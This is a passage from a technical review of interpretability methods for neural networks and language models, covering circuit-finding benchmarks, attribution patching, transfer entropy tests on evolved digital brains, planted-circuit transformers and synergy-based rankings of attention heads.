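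There are two summary scores. The *circuit performance ratio* is the area under the curve of f against circuit size, so it is higher for circuits that perform the task better, even if they outperform the full model. The *circuit–model distance* is the area between the curve and 1, so f = 1.2 adds as much distance as f = 0.8. Here are the average distances over the eleven model–task combinations for which Mueller and colleagues report results, where lower is better.

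| Method | Average circuit–model distance |
|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.72 |
| Information flow routes | 0.61 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.39 |
| The same with integrated gradients | 0.32 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations layer by layer | 0.09 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.07 |

Scoring connections clearly did better than scoring whole components, partly because the benchmark counts a component as all of its outgoing connections, which makes component circuits large. The version of EAP-IG that blends inputs had the best average on both summary scores, but its average distance was only about 0.01 better than that of plain edge attribution patching. On the indirect-object task, its distance for Qwen was 0.02, compared with 0.15 for the plain method, but on the harder science questions it was slightly worse for Llama (0.22 against 0.18).

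Information flow routes did worse than random circuits on three of the eleven combinations in Mueller and colleagues' table, although they describe the routes as significantly better than random. The test also favours methods that use the same pairs of prompts as the evaluation. When edge attribution patching used average activations instead, its distance on GPT-2 small's indirect-object task rose from 0.03 to 0.29. Information flow routes use no second prompt, so they include components that matter equally for both prompts, which the benchmark treats as irrelevant.

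The distance gives little weight to small circuits, which are the ones people hope to understand. Circuits with 50% to 100% of the connections account for half of the range, and those with less than 1% account for about a hundredth. A method could fail completely on every circuit with up to 1% of the connections, be perfect from 2% upward, and still get a distance of about 0.01.

More surprisingly, exact patching of connections didn't always do best. On the indirect-object task, it scored 0.02 with GPT-2 small, but with Qwen it scored 0.49, far worse than the methods that approximate it. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because they could only run it on fewer examples, and because it measures each connection alone, which may not predict what happens when the benchmark removes many together.

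The blended inputs in EAP-IG may help with the second problem. In the earlier example of two components feeding a sigmoid neuron, removing both lowers the output by 0.5, but removing either one alone has almost no effect. If both components shrink together along the path, integrated gradients assigns each half of the joint effect, or 0.25. This greatly overestimates the effect of patching one component, but it is more useful for building a circuit than the exact effect, which is close to zero.

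In a 2025 shared task using the benchmark, teams improved on the original circuit scores mainly by combining several methods and regularising the scores. Zhang and Wang report that their second-order correction also improves results on MIB. They also tested how accurate GIM, a gradient method designed for faithfulness at the level of connections, is at making estimates for single heads. It did significantly worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task, so a method that does well on connection-level faithfulness can still give poor estimates for single heads.

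### What agreement with patching validates

If an attribution method matches patching on a set of prompts, an auditor can use it to predict the effect of replacing one component on similar prompts with the same kind of replacement. The match gives no new evidence about whether the replacement was sensible. If patching gives a misleading result because it puts the network in an unnatural state, an accurate estimate of that result is misleading too.

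Even when each component's score is accurate, the sum of the scores may not equal the effect of patching the components together. Suppose the output is the product of two activations, A × B, both equal to 1, and the patch sets each to 0. Attribution patching gives −1 for A and −1 for B, which are the exact effects of patching each alone. The scores sum to −2, but patching both lowers the output only from 1 to 0. The missing term is δ_A × H_AB × δ_B, where δ_A and δ_B are the changes in A and B, and H_AB is the rate at which the slope for A changes with B. Here it is (−1) × 1 × (−1) = 1, which brings the total to −1.

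Zhang and Wang leave out such terms because calculating them for n components takes on the order of n² extra backward passes, or about 20,000 per prompt for GPT-2 small's 144 heads. Zhang, Zheng and Wang also warn that accurate estimates for single components don't imply a faithful circuit. An auditor who builds a circuit from attribution scores therefore has to run it with everything else replaced, even if patching has confirmed every score.

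## Tests on systems whose wiring is known

When researchers check attribution against patching, they assume patching's results are correct. To test whether patching or any other method identifies the true drivers, they need a system whose connections they know independently. They give the method only the information it would have in a real audit, then compare its results with the known connections.

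The *hit rate* is the share of real connections that the method reports, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of unconnected pairs that it reports as connected. Most pairs of components in a large system have no direct connection, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false links than true ones.

### Transfer entropy in evolved digital brains

Tehrani-Saleh and Adami tested transfer entropy on small artificial networks they call digital brains (*Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?*, 2020). Each brain has 16 neurons, and each neuron is either 0 or 1. Each logic gate reads two neurons and writes to one at the next time step. If several gates write to the same neuron, it becomes 1 when any of them outputs 1. Simulated evolution chose the gates and their connections. For each of two tasks, Tehrani-Saleh and Adami evolved 100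 populations for 10,000 generations and kept one of the best brains from each population.

In the motion-detection task, two neighbouring sensors each report whether they detect something at two successive moments. The brain must classify the 16 possible patterns as movement in one direction (three patterns), movement in the other (three) or no movement (ten). In the sound-localisation task, two sensors act as ears and receive the same sound at slightly different times, and the brain must identify which of five angles the sound came from. Evolution produced 98 perfect brains for the first task and 71 for the second.

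To build the answer key, Tehrani-Saleh and Adami first listed which neurons each gate reads and writes. They then worked out each neuron's next value as a logical function of all 16 neurons, and removed any connection that did not affect that value. Suppose one gate writes A AND B to a neuron, and another writes a copy of A. The neuron then always equals A, so B does not influence it even though the two are connected.

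This key covers all 65,536 possible states of the brain, but a brain performing its task visits very few of them. If one input to an AND gate stays at 0 throughout the task, the other input has no effect on the gate's output, and ablating it during the task would change nothing. The key still lists that other input as an influence, so failing to detect it counts as a miss for transfer entropy.

As the XOR examples showed, pairwise scores can be zero for two inputs that jointly determine a neuron. To find out how often this matters, Tehrani-Saleh and Adami removed each gate in turn and counted it as essential if the brain then made mistakes. They plotted the frequency of each gate type but didn't state the numbers. Their other averages imply that a motion brain has about 0.7 XOR-type gates among its 5.2 essential gates, and a sound brain has about 1.6 among its 7.1, assuming no essential gate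 has a constant output.

To estimate the error from these gates, they compared each gate's output entropy with the sum of the transfer entropies from its two inputs. When the inputs are independent fair bits, the sum falls short by 1 bit for an XOR gate and 0.19 bit for an AND or OR gate, with no shortfall for a gate that copies one input. The average shortfall was 1.33 bits per motion brain and 2.39 bits per sound brain.

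For the test itself, they recorded every neuron in every possible trial and counted any transfer entropy above zero as a reported link.

| Average per brain | Motion detection | Sound localisation |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded snapshots | 64 | 20 |
| True links reported | 6.8 | 10.1 |
| False links reported | 19.0 | 45.1 |
| Hit rate | 73.1% | 78.7% |
| False-alarm rate | 7.7% | 18.5% |

The averages imply that about 26% of the reported links were real in the motion task and about 18% in the sound task. Picking pairs at random would do much worse, since only about 4% to 5% of all pairs had a real link. An auditor could use the scores to shorten a list of candidates, but most of the remaining candidates would not be real links.

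Tehrani-Saleh and Adami conclude that the accuracy of transfer entropy depends strongly on the task, and they trace the misses to XOR-type and similar gates. But these gates don't explain why the error rates differ between tasks, because sound brains had more of them and also had the higher hit rate. The tasks differed mainly in false alarms, and a more likely cause of that difference is the amount of data. The 20 snapshots of a sound brain contain only 15 steps from one moment to the next, compared with 48 for a motion brain. For two unrelated binary neurons, chance alone would give an average transfer entropy of roughly 0.1 bit with 15 steps and 0.03 bit with 48.

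Recording for longer wouldn't help, because the brains are deterministic and would repeat the same sequences. Some of the reported links ran backwards, from a neuron to one that feeds it. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami attributed these to accidental matches between repeating signals. They scored each pair of neurons without conditioning on the rest, so shared inputs probably caused other false links. Starting the brains from random states would have supplied more varied data, but that would have been an intervention.

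These conditions were otherwise good for transfer entropy, because the recordings had no noise, included every neuron, and needed no binning, and the correct time delay was always one step.

### Granger causality and lesions on a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I. Engineers understand this chip completely, and a simulation reproduces the state of each of its 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

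In the lesion experiment, Jonas and Kording forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. Lesions to 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, and 186 stopped only one. The rest had no effect. They call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that some transistors are specialised for Donkey Kong, because the transistors belong to general-purpose parts such as adders.

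If forcing a transistor on stops the game, that transistor does drive the result, in the sense used throughout these sections. But the effect of the lesion doesn't show what the transistor does. About 80% of the transistors that mattered to any game mattered to all three. Similarly, Li and Subramani found that circuits for different language tasks consist largely of the same MLPs.

The experiment could also miss transistors that drive the output. Forcing a transistor on changes nothing if it was on anyway, and single lesions can't find transistors that compensate for each other's loss. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* discusses the chip experiment as a test of the common assumption that enough single perturbations will eventually reveal a system's causal structure.

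Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would be more informative if the experimenter could control exactly which code the chip ran. If the chip did the same addition at every step, for instance, a lesion that stopped the addition would point to the adder.

For the Granger analysis, Jonas and Kording averaged the switching activity within five regions of the chip, as an electrode averages over nearby neurons. They conditioned each score on the other recorded regions. The results were partly right:

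| Finding | Actual design |
|---|---|
| The decoder, which turns instructions into control signals, affects the status bits | Correct |
| The registers, which store numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds results | Correct |
| The two parts of the decoder affect each other (Donkey Kong) | False link: they work independently |
| The accumulator does not affect the registers (Pitfall) | Missed link |

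The false link may well come from a hidden common driver. Both parts of the decoder respond to instructions from memory, which was not among the five regions, so conditioning on the other regions couldn't remove its influence. The missed link is harder to interpret, because the design shows only that the accumulator can affect the registers, and the game may have rarely used that route during the recordings. Jonas and Kording also don't count correct and incorrect links over all pairs of regions, so their examples don't establish how common these errors are.

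They also found misleading correlations in single transistors. The activity of a few transistors closely followed the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel, so a probe for brightness would have selected them, although none of those shown in the paper has a direct role in setting that brightness.

Other tests of Granger methods in neuroscience have reached conflicting conclusions. Cadotte, DeMarse and colleagues (2008), in *Causal Measures of Structure and Plasticity in Simulated and Living Neural Networks*, claim that three Granger-based methods together can give a relatively complete picture of a network's causal structure. Srinivasan and Stevens (2011), in *Robustness and fault tolerance make brains harder to study*, discuss a finding that the mechanisms that keep a brain circuit working when its properties change also make Granger analysis fail. The same problem could affect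 audits of language models, which also compensate for damage.

### Transformers with planted circuits

The surest way to know a transformer's circuit is to build the transformer from a known program. Tracr, a tool from 2023, does this without training. A researcher writes a program in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to what attention heads and MLPs can do, and Tracr converts it into transformer weights that carry out the program.

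The resulting models differ a lot from trained ones. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out that most of the models' weights and activations are zero, and that the models never store several features in the same neurons, which trained networks seem to do. A method could succeed on them just by picking out whatever isn't zero. InterpBench therefore contains 86 small transformers, each trained by gradient descent to implement a specified circuit. For 85 of them the circuit comes from a Tracr program, and for the other it is a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit.

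Suppose a program computes an intermediate value V, and the researchers choose head 3 of the network to hold it. During training, they replace head 3's activation with its activation from another input, and replace V in the program with its value from that same input. The training penalises any difference between the network's output and the program's.

This procedure alone does not stop components outside the circuit from affecting the output. For example, if the program should output 3x + 2, one component could compute that correctly while two others add x and subtract x. The output would be right, and swapping the planted component would have the right effect, but swapping either of the others would also change the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore also penalized any change in the output from swapping a component outside the circuit. They trained their 16 main models until every swap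 in the validation data gave the right result.

They then checked the finished models with other kinds of ablation. With mean ablation, only components in the planted circuit affected the output. With zero ablation, some components outside it did too. This is expected, because the training allows an outside component to contribute a constant, which zero ablation removes. So even a planted circuit is the right answer only for certain kinds of ablation.

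Gupta and colleagues compared five ways of finding the circuit's connections on the 16 main models: ACDC, which patches connections one at a time; edge attribution patching, with and without integrated gradients; and two versions of *subnetwork probing*, which uses gradient descent to learn which components or connections to keep. They scored each method by the area under the curve of hit rate against false-alarm rate. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen connection in the circuit ranks above a randomly chosen one outside it, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

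ACDC did significantly better than every method except edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. A randomly drawn ACDC score beat one from the component version of subnetwork probing about three times in four. Earlier comparisons of those two methods, on a few tasks with mostly hand-found circuits, had shown no clear winner. Gupta and colleagues take the lack of a significant difference between ACDC and integrated gradients as evidence that they are equally good, but a test on 16 models could easily miss a moderate difference. On one model, every method except plain edge attribution patching beat ACDC.

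Plain edge attribution patching did poorly, although Syed and colleagues had found it better than ACDC at recovering published circuits. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their models and suspect that training to a perfect score caused them. If so, the poor result is partly due to how they trained the circuits into the models. The benchmark probably also favours methods that intervene, because the training used interventions to enforce the circuit.

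### Checking a trained transformer against an algorithm

A planted circuit can't show what ordinary training produces. Lu, Schmidt and Zhao, in *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?*, trained a two-layer transformer in the usual way to add 1 to a binary number, a task for which theorists had already written down an algorithm that a transformer could use. For each output bit, the algorithm has three steps:

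1. Copy the corresponding input bit.
2. Compute the carry, which is 1 if all the lower bits are 1.
3. Output the XOR of the copied bit and the carry.

For example, adding 1 to 0011 gives 0100. The second bit from the left flips because both bits to its right are 1.

They tested for each step with *distributed alignment search*, which looks for a direction in a component's activations that holds a given variable. The search replaces the activation along a direction with its value from another input, and adjusts the direction until the output changes as the algorithm predicts. For 16-bit numbers, the predictions were right 98% of the time for the copied bit, 96% for the carry and 97% for the output, where chance is 50%. The best locations were the first layer's attention, the first layer's MLP and the second layer's MLP, in the order the algorithm requires.

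Lu and colleagues also tested whether the directions linear probes use to read a variable work for changing it. The probes decoded all three variables with at least 97% accuracy, but when the researchers made their swaps along the probes' directions, the algorithm predicted the output only 68% to 82% of the time. The network did use these variables, so the probes had found the right information, but the best directions for reading the variables were poor for controlling them.

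Lu and colleagues included controls to show that the search wouldn't confirm just any algorithm. When they replaced XOR with OR in the specification, the score for the output step fell to 54%, which is hard to explain. XOR and OR give different answers only when the copied bit and the carry are both 1, and adding 1 to a random 16-bit number changes only about two bits on average. The two operations therefore agree on about 94% of output bits, so a network that computes XOR should usually pass a test for OR. The score could be near chance if the test inputs had unusually many carries, but Lu and colleagues say they left the other variables unconstrained.

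A second control, which tested the addition algorithm on a network trained to subtract 1, has the same problem. The output step again scored close to chance, although both tasks copy most bits. The untrained network, which scored about 50%, is a sound control, but it shows only that the result depends on training. The high scores are therefore weaker evidence for the exact algorithm than they appear.

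### How far the results carry over

Gupta and colleagues describe their benchmark as a worst-case test, arguing that a method that can't find circuits in these small models won't give faithful results in the largest ones. The results for plain edge attribution patching cast doubt on this argument. The method did poorly on their benchmark, but it did almost as well as the best method on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which mostly uses ordinary language models. A model with a planted circuit can be hard for a method for reasons that don't apply elsewhere, such as unusually small gradients.

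Success on a planted model is also limited evidence, because these models lack much of what makes language models difficult to analyse. Each one runs a single algorithm, so a method doesn't have to separate the circuit from components that serve many tasks. The training also penalises self-repair, because the output has to follow the swapped value after a swap, and a backup component that restored the original answer would prevent that. Lu and colleagues studied a network that learned without such penalties, but they leave open whether larger networks that do many tasks also keep each variable in a single direction.

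Some of the errors in the digital brains would probably shrink in a language model, because an auditor can record millions of different tokens, so chance matches between short sequences matter less. But a model with 1,000 heads has so many pairs of heads that, if few of them have a real link, even the lower of the two false-alarm rates would give almost 40,000 false links. Nobody can infer from two small tasks how often a language model combines its components in an XOR-like way.

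### The test that is missing

None of these studies measured how well an information-flow statistic recovers a circuit planted in a transformer. Gupta and colleagues compared five methods, all of which use interventions or gradients, and Lu and colleagues used probes to look for variables rather than connections.

The InterpBench models would make such a test fairly easy to run. An experimenter could record every head and MLP, score each possible connection by mutual information, transfer entropy over layers or M-information flow, and calculate the same area-under-the-curve measure used for ACDC. The main difficulty is that the test might be too easy, because Gupta and colleagues expect components outside the circuit to be constant on the task's inputs, so their scores would all be zero.

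A fair test would therefore need decoys. The experimenter could train an extra head to carry a copy of one of the circuit's variables, while the second penalty keeps that head from affecting the output. This decoy would be like B in the running example. Adding more decoys would show how the false-alarm rate depends on the number of shared inputs, and planting duplicate or XOR-like components would show how the miss rate depends on the number of those components.

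The binary-addition task shows what to expect in one case. Both the copied bit and the carry drive every output bit, since flipping either one always flips the output. For random 16-bit numbers, the true values in bits are:

| Output bit | Copied bit and output | Carry and output | Carry and output, given the copied bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Next to last | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Third from last | 0.19 | 0 | 0.81 |
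| First | 0.9995 | 0 | 0.0005 |

Pairwise mutual information misses the carry at every position. Conditioning on the copied bit reveals the carry near the end of the number, except at the last position, where it is always 1. At the first position, the carry is 1 for only one in 32,768 inputs, so an auditor with a few thousand recordings would probably never see it change.

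## What happens when information-flow scores are checked by ablation in trained networks

Several teams have run a simpler check than planting a circuit. They score the components of an ordinary trained network, remove or alter the ones with the highest scores, and measure how the output changes. This can show whether high-scoring components matter more than the rest, but not whether the scores identify every driver, because nobody has the full list.

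### Early pruning tests

Davis and colleagues used ablation to test Neural Information Flow scores in 2019. They trained two very small networks, one to tell apart three species of iris and one to detect forged banknotes, and both were at least 96% accurate. Setting the lowest-scoring connections to zero reduced accuracy only slightly at first, but once enough were gone, accuracy settled at about 33%, which is chance for the three iris species. The test is weak evidence about the score because the deleted weights included those of neurons with zero activation, which add nothing to the output and can be removed harmlessly whatever their score.

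Davis and colleagues also compared the input-feature rankings from their method, Neural Information Flow, and from integrated gradients with raw mutual information. They used a statistic that is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Neural Information Flow scored 1.0, the worst possible match, and integrated gradients scored 0.25. Davis and colleagues mistakenly took the higher score as evidence that their method did better.

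Venkatesh and colleagues designed a much more informative test in 2021. They considered networks that predict a label, such as whether a person has a high income, and pick up a bias related to a protected attribute, such as sex. They treated the label and the attribute as separate messages and calculated the M-information flow of each, calling the first accuracy flow and the second bias flow. If these flows identify the connections that drive the output, cutting those with high bias flow should make the output less biased, and cutting those with high accuracy flow should make it less accurate.

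They started with synthetic data. Each example had three numerical features, each giving noisy information about the label. The protected attribute strongly affected two of the features but had no effect on the third or on the label. They trained 100 networks on this data, each with a single hidden layer of three neurons and different random starting weights. They set aside half the data to estimate the flows.

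When connections were deleted one at a time, those with larger flows tended to cause larger drops in accuracy or bias. However, straight lines fitted to the results explained only a small part of the variation. Some of the relationship is also built into the score, which multiplies a neuron's flow by the size of the connection's weight. Deleting a large weight disturbs the next neuron more than deleting a small one, whatever information the connection carries.

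The pruning experiment by Venkatesh and colleagues is better evidence. They ranked neurons or connections by the ratio of bias flow to accuracy flow and gradually shrank the weights of those at the top. On average, they could cut bias by almost 10 percentage points while losing only 2 points of accuracy. When they inverted the ratio, accuracy held steady for a while before falling, and bias rose. The size of the weights can't explain this difference, because it enters both rankings of connections in the same way. They suspect that bias rose because more biased neurons compensated for the weakened ones.

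They repeated the experiment on records from the 1994 US census, with sex as the protected attribute and an income above $50,000 as the label. They balanced the numbers of men and women and of high and low earners, then skewed the labels two to one towards high incomes for men and low incomes for women. The flows predicted the effect of deleting a connection better than on the synthetic data. In a slightly larger network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, shrinking two whole neurons gave a better trade-off than shrinking six separate connections, although both changed six weights.

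The largest network had five hidden layers of six neurons each and classified handwritten digits. Pruning by the ratio still worked, though it took more pruning to get a similar trade-off. But the correlations between the flow on a single connection and the effect of deleting it were low and not consistently significant. Venkatesh and colleagues think that no single connection matters much in a network of this size, which would leave little effect to predict. They had also switched to a faster estimator based on correlations, so poorer estimates may partly explain the result.

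The decline is a bad sign for language models, which are far larger than a network with thirty hidden neurons. In a network with one hidden layer, every hidden neuron is one step from the output, so there is little room for a component like B, which carries information that the network doesn't use. A deeper network has many more places where information can go unused.

### The synergistic core

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to language models in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*. They followed a method from brain research, where an earlier study found mostly synergistic interactions among regions linked to complex thought and mostly redundant ones among sensory and motor regions.

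They used 60 prompts, ranging from grammar corrections to imaginative writing. For each prompt, the model generated 100 tokens while the team recorded the norm of every attention head's output. Each head was thus reduced to a series of 100 numbers per prompt. For every pair of heads, they then calculated how much the two current norms reveal about the next two:

I(X₁, X₂ ; X₁′, X₂′)

X₁ and X₂ are the norms at one token, and X₁′ and X₂′ are the norms at the next. *Integrated information decomposition*, or ΦID, divides this quantity into 16 parts. At each token, the information can be redundant, unique to one head, unique to the other or synergistic, and each part is one combination of these options across the two tokens. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used only two parts: *persistent synergy* (synergistic at both tokens) and *persistent redundancy* (redundant at both).

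They averaged synergy and redundancy over all of a head's partners, ranked the heads on both, and subtracted the redundancy rank from the synergy rank. A head that ranks 900th from the bottom for synergy and 200th from the bottom for redundancy would get 700. In models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, the middle layers were the most synergistic and the early and late layers the most redundant. They also tested DeepSeek V2 Lite, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many specialised blocks called experts. The same pattern appeared when they scored its experts instead of heads. They named the middle region the *synergistic core*.

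In the first of three interventions, they switched off heads or experts one after another in four models, starting with the most synergistic, and compared the effect with that of five random orders. The intact and ablated models both received text the intact model had written, so small differences couldn't build up from word to word. Next-token predictions changed more under the synergistic order than under the random ones.

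Next, they added random noise to the weights of a quarter of the heads or experts and tested the models on MATH, a benchmark of competition math problems. Accuracy fell most when they chose the most synergistic quarter, least when they chose the most redundant quarter, and by an amount in between when they chose at random.

Finally, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small math model, while updating only half of its heads. Which half they updated made no significant difference under supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions. But under reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and is rewarded for its results, updating the synergistic half gave the highest accuracy on MATH. The advantage had a *Hedges' g* of about 1.4 over a random half and about 5.0 over the redundant half.

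Hedges' g is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups, so it doesn't give the gain in accuracy. If runs in the same group typically differed by half a percentage point, a g of 5.0 would be a gap of a little under 3 points. With only five runs per group, the g of 1.4 for the advantage over random heads is very uncertain, and the true value could be anywhere from about zero to almost 3. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues took the checkpoint with the best MATH score out of six from each run, which inflates all three averages and could favour whichever group fluctuated most. The advantage over the redundant half is probably too large to be explained by the small number of runs or the choice of checkpoints.

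### What the synergy score rewards

These experiments are good evidence that the highest-ranked heads matter more than the lowest-ranked ones. It is less clear that the highest-ranked heads matter because they combine information.

The tokens drive all the recorded series, and this shared dependence makes heads look redundant. If two norms were identical copies of one signal, ΦID would count all the information as persistent redundancy and none as persistent synergy. The shared tokens therefore don't directly explain the synergistic core, but they may explain much of the redundant periphery, where heads might follow the current token more closely. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues didn't condition on the token, so their scores don't show how much of the periphery the tokens explain.

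A high synergy score has a different weakness, because two unrelated heads can get one. Riedl and Rosas report that the study used the minimum-mutual-information rule, which already gave an odd result when the target was a pair of independent bits. The same problem occurs in ΦID.

Suppose each head's norm is either high or low and keeps its last value 90% of the time, independently of the other head. Each norm's current value then gives 1 − H(0.1), or 0.53 bits, of information about its own next value and none about the other's. ΦID starts from the 16 quantities below, in bits, where "either" means the smallest value over the two heads.

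| Information from the present of | About the next value of either | About head 1's next value | About head 2's next value | About both next values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either head | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Head 1 | 0 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Head 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Both heads | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 1.06 |

Persistent redundancy is the top-left entry, 0. To get persistent synergy, one adds the four corner entries and the four in the centre, then subtracts the remaining eight:

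2.12 + 1.06 − 2.12 = 1.06 bits

This equals all the information that the pair's present state gives about its future. Two unrelated, slowly changing signals therefore look strongly synergistic and not at all redundant.

The ranking may then partly reflect how steady a head's norm is from token to token, and how little it has in common with other heads' norms. These could still be real properties of the middle layers, and they might explain the ablation results, since a head that behaves unlike any other is less likely to have a backup. But they wouldn't be evidence that the heads integrate information.

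One could test this by pairing a head's series from one prompt with another head's series from a different prompt, so that the two can't have interacted. If the middle layers still scored highest, the score would be measuring properties of individual heads. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues report no such control.

Pairwise scores also miss information that only three or more heads carry together, and Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the ranking reflects only synergy between two heads. They also propose that a system's behaviour should count as emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to the task. The ranking doesn't meet that standard either, because the only outcomes in its formula are the next values of the same two norms. (Rosas is an author of both papers, so the later one isn't an independent endorsement.)

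The ablations don't fill the gap, because they test the importance of a set of heads as a whole. To show that two heads act synergistically on the output, an experimenter would have to remove each alone and both together. If removing either head alone lowered accuracy by 1 point and removing both lowered it by 5, the 3 points beyond the sum of the individual effects would be a joint effect. Removing a quarter of the model's heads at once can't separate joint effects from individual ones.

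### Controls for layer and size

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues matched their comparison groups by number of parameters. This is normally equivalent to matching the number of heads, since heads in the same model are normally the same size. They do not describe matching by layer. The synergistic heads cluster in the middle of the network, while a random set is spread throughout it, so layer position is a serious alternative explanation for the results.

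In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, a quarter of the heads is 256. If these all come from the middle 16 layers, those layers lose half of their heads, whereas a random set takes about a quarter of the heads in each layer. When heads can compensate for each other's loss, removing half of a layer's heads may do more than twice the damage of removing a quarter. Ablating the concentrated set could then do more harm than ablating the random one, even if every head were equally important.

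This explanation may be wrong. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues discuss several earlier studies which found that removing whole middle layers does surprisingly little harm, so it wasn't obvious in advance that disturbing the middle would be worst. The null result for supervised fine-tuning is also some evidence against the idea that middle layers are simply a better place to train. The team's explanation is that supervised fine-tuning encourages memorisation, which any part of the network can do, while reinforcement learning encourages generalisation. However, they tested both methods only on MATH, and the reinforcement learning used MATH's training problems, so the experiment doesn't show how well the gains carry over to other kinds of task.

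The ablation test also needs to control for the size of each head's output. Removing a head that regularly writes a long vector into the residual stream will probably do more damage, whether or not its norm has any synergy with other norms. The team had already recorded the norms, so they could compare the most and least synergistic heads within each layer, matched for average output norm, without further recording.

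Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues tested whether the pattern comes from the transformer architecture itself. They used Pythia-1B, a language model whose developers published copies saved throughout its training. Every copy has the same architecture, but in the earliest ones the scores showed no clear pattern across layers. The peak in the middle layers appeared gradually during training and then stabilised. This is strong evidence, at least for this one model, that architecture alone doesn't explain the pattern.

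This test does not rule out the layer or common-driver explanation. During training, heads also come to respond to particular tokens, and some layers come to do more important work than others. Either change could explain a pattern that grows during training as easily as an increase in synergy could.

### Other rankings of heads

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, used almost the same score to study reasoning. Their score is the difference between persistent synergy, which they call "composition", and persistent redundancy, which they call "preservation". They computed it on ten grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark. In five models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, the highest-scoring heads were again concentrated away from the outermost layers.

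They then removed heads from Gemma3-12B-IT in order of their scores, by setting weights to zero, and measured its accuracy on GSM8K. Removing the composition heads first reduced accuracy the most, removing the preservation heads first reduced it the least, and random orders fell in between. They left out the first and last layers, so the result can't depend on damage to those two. But they don't describe matching heads by depth among the remaining layers, where the heads with the highest scores were concentrated in particular layers.

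Their other interventions acted on whole layers. In one, they subtracted what an earlier layer had written from a later layer's input and reran only that later layer, which tests for direct dependence. Later layers depended most on what the middle layers had written. This is useful evidence about the middle layers, but it doesn't test the head scores.

The location of the core also varies. In Qwen3-4B it lies in the early-to-middle layers, and when Zhang and colleagues scored MLPs alone in Qwen3-8B, composition increased gradually with depth. They say the core doesn't have to be at the exact centre, only away from the outermost layers, but many patterns would fit that description.

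*A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) reports widespread redundancy among attention heads in the first layers of GPT-2 and BERT. The analysis used the positions each head attended to most in place of the head's output, and estimated the mutual information between heads from 500 maths problems. In BERT, nearly every pair of heads shared 6.215 nats.

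That number is the natural logarithm of 500, which is exactly the score two heads get if each produces a different sequence of positions for every problem. Each head's sequence then identifies the problem, and therefore the other head's sequence, even if the heads have nothing else in common. The reported redundancy among groups of three heads may have the same cause. The value for one such group in GPT-2, about 5.4 nats, is close to the lowest pairwise scores in the layer, which would follow if two of the heads identified every problem and the third head's sequences were slightly less varied.

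Bouchaffra also tested a pruning rule that removes the heads with the lowest importance, defined as a head's own entropy plus half of its total mutual information with the other heads in its layer. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% of GPT-2's heads raised its perplexity on GSM8K, a measure of how badly it predicts the text, from 28.4 to 33.4. Removing the same share at random raised it to about 38. When fewer than about 12% of the heads were removed, random removal sometimes did better. The method took the same share of heads from every layer, which avoids concentrating the damage in a few layers.

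This rule treats a head as more important if it shares information with other heads, whereas in the other two studies redundancy makes a head less important. All three rankings still separated important heads from unimportant ones better than chance. In TinyLlama, Bouchaffra's scores peaked in the middle layers, as the synergy scores do in other models. The measures differ in too many ways to compare directly, but opposite theories of redundancy can't both explain the success, so beating random removal is weak support for the theory behind a score.

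Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads*, studied models that answer questions about images and sometimes describe things that aren't there. They scored each head by running it on the full input, with the image masked, with the text masked, and with both masked, then comparing the outputs on a similarity scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose the similarity between a head's output and its original output is 0.9 with the image masked, 0.8 with the text masked and 0.5 with both masked. The total information is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The text contributes 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, because the text alone restores that much similarity, and the image contributes 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The remainder counts as synergy, here 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.3 = −0.2. Qin and colleagues concede that this isn't a true measure of synergy. They mostly classify heads by the balance between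 image and text, so a "synergy head" is one in which neither clearly dominates.

They found that the balance in these heads shifted when a model hallucinated, and they corrected it. If the image supplies 30% of a head's information and the target is 50%, they multiply the head's image values by about 1.67 and its text values by about 0.71. With this correction, the percentage of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 51.0% to 36.9%. In a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it fell from 27.2% to 23.3%. They also report that reducing the image's share caused hallucinations in answers that had been correct.

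The balance between image and text in these heads therefore affects what the models write. It is less clear whether the synergy label picks out the right heads. EAH, an earlier method that strengthens attention to the image without using these categories, reached 36.4% on the same test with LLaVA-1.5-7B, although its captions mentioned fewer of the objects that were present.

All four of these studies intervened, but only one of them equalised the damage across layers.

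| Study | Basis of the ranking | Intervention | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues | Norms of head or expert outputs | Removal, noise, training | Random or redundant components, not matched by layer |
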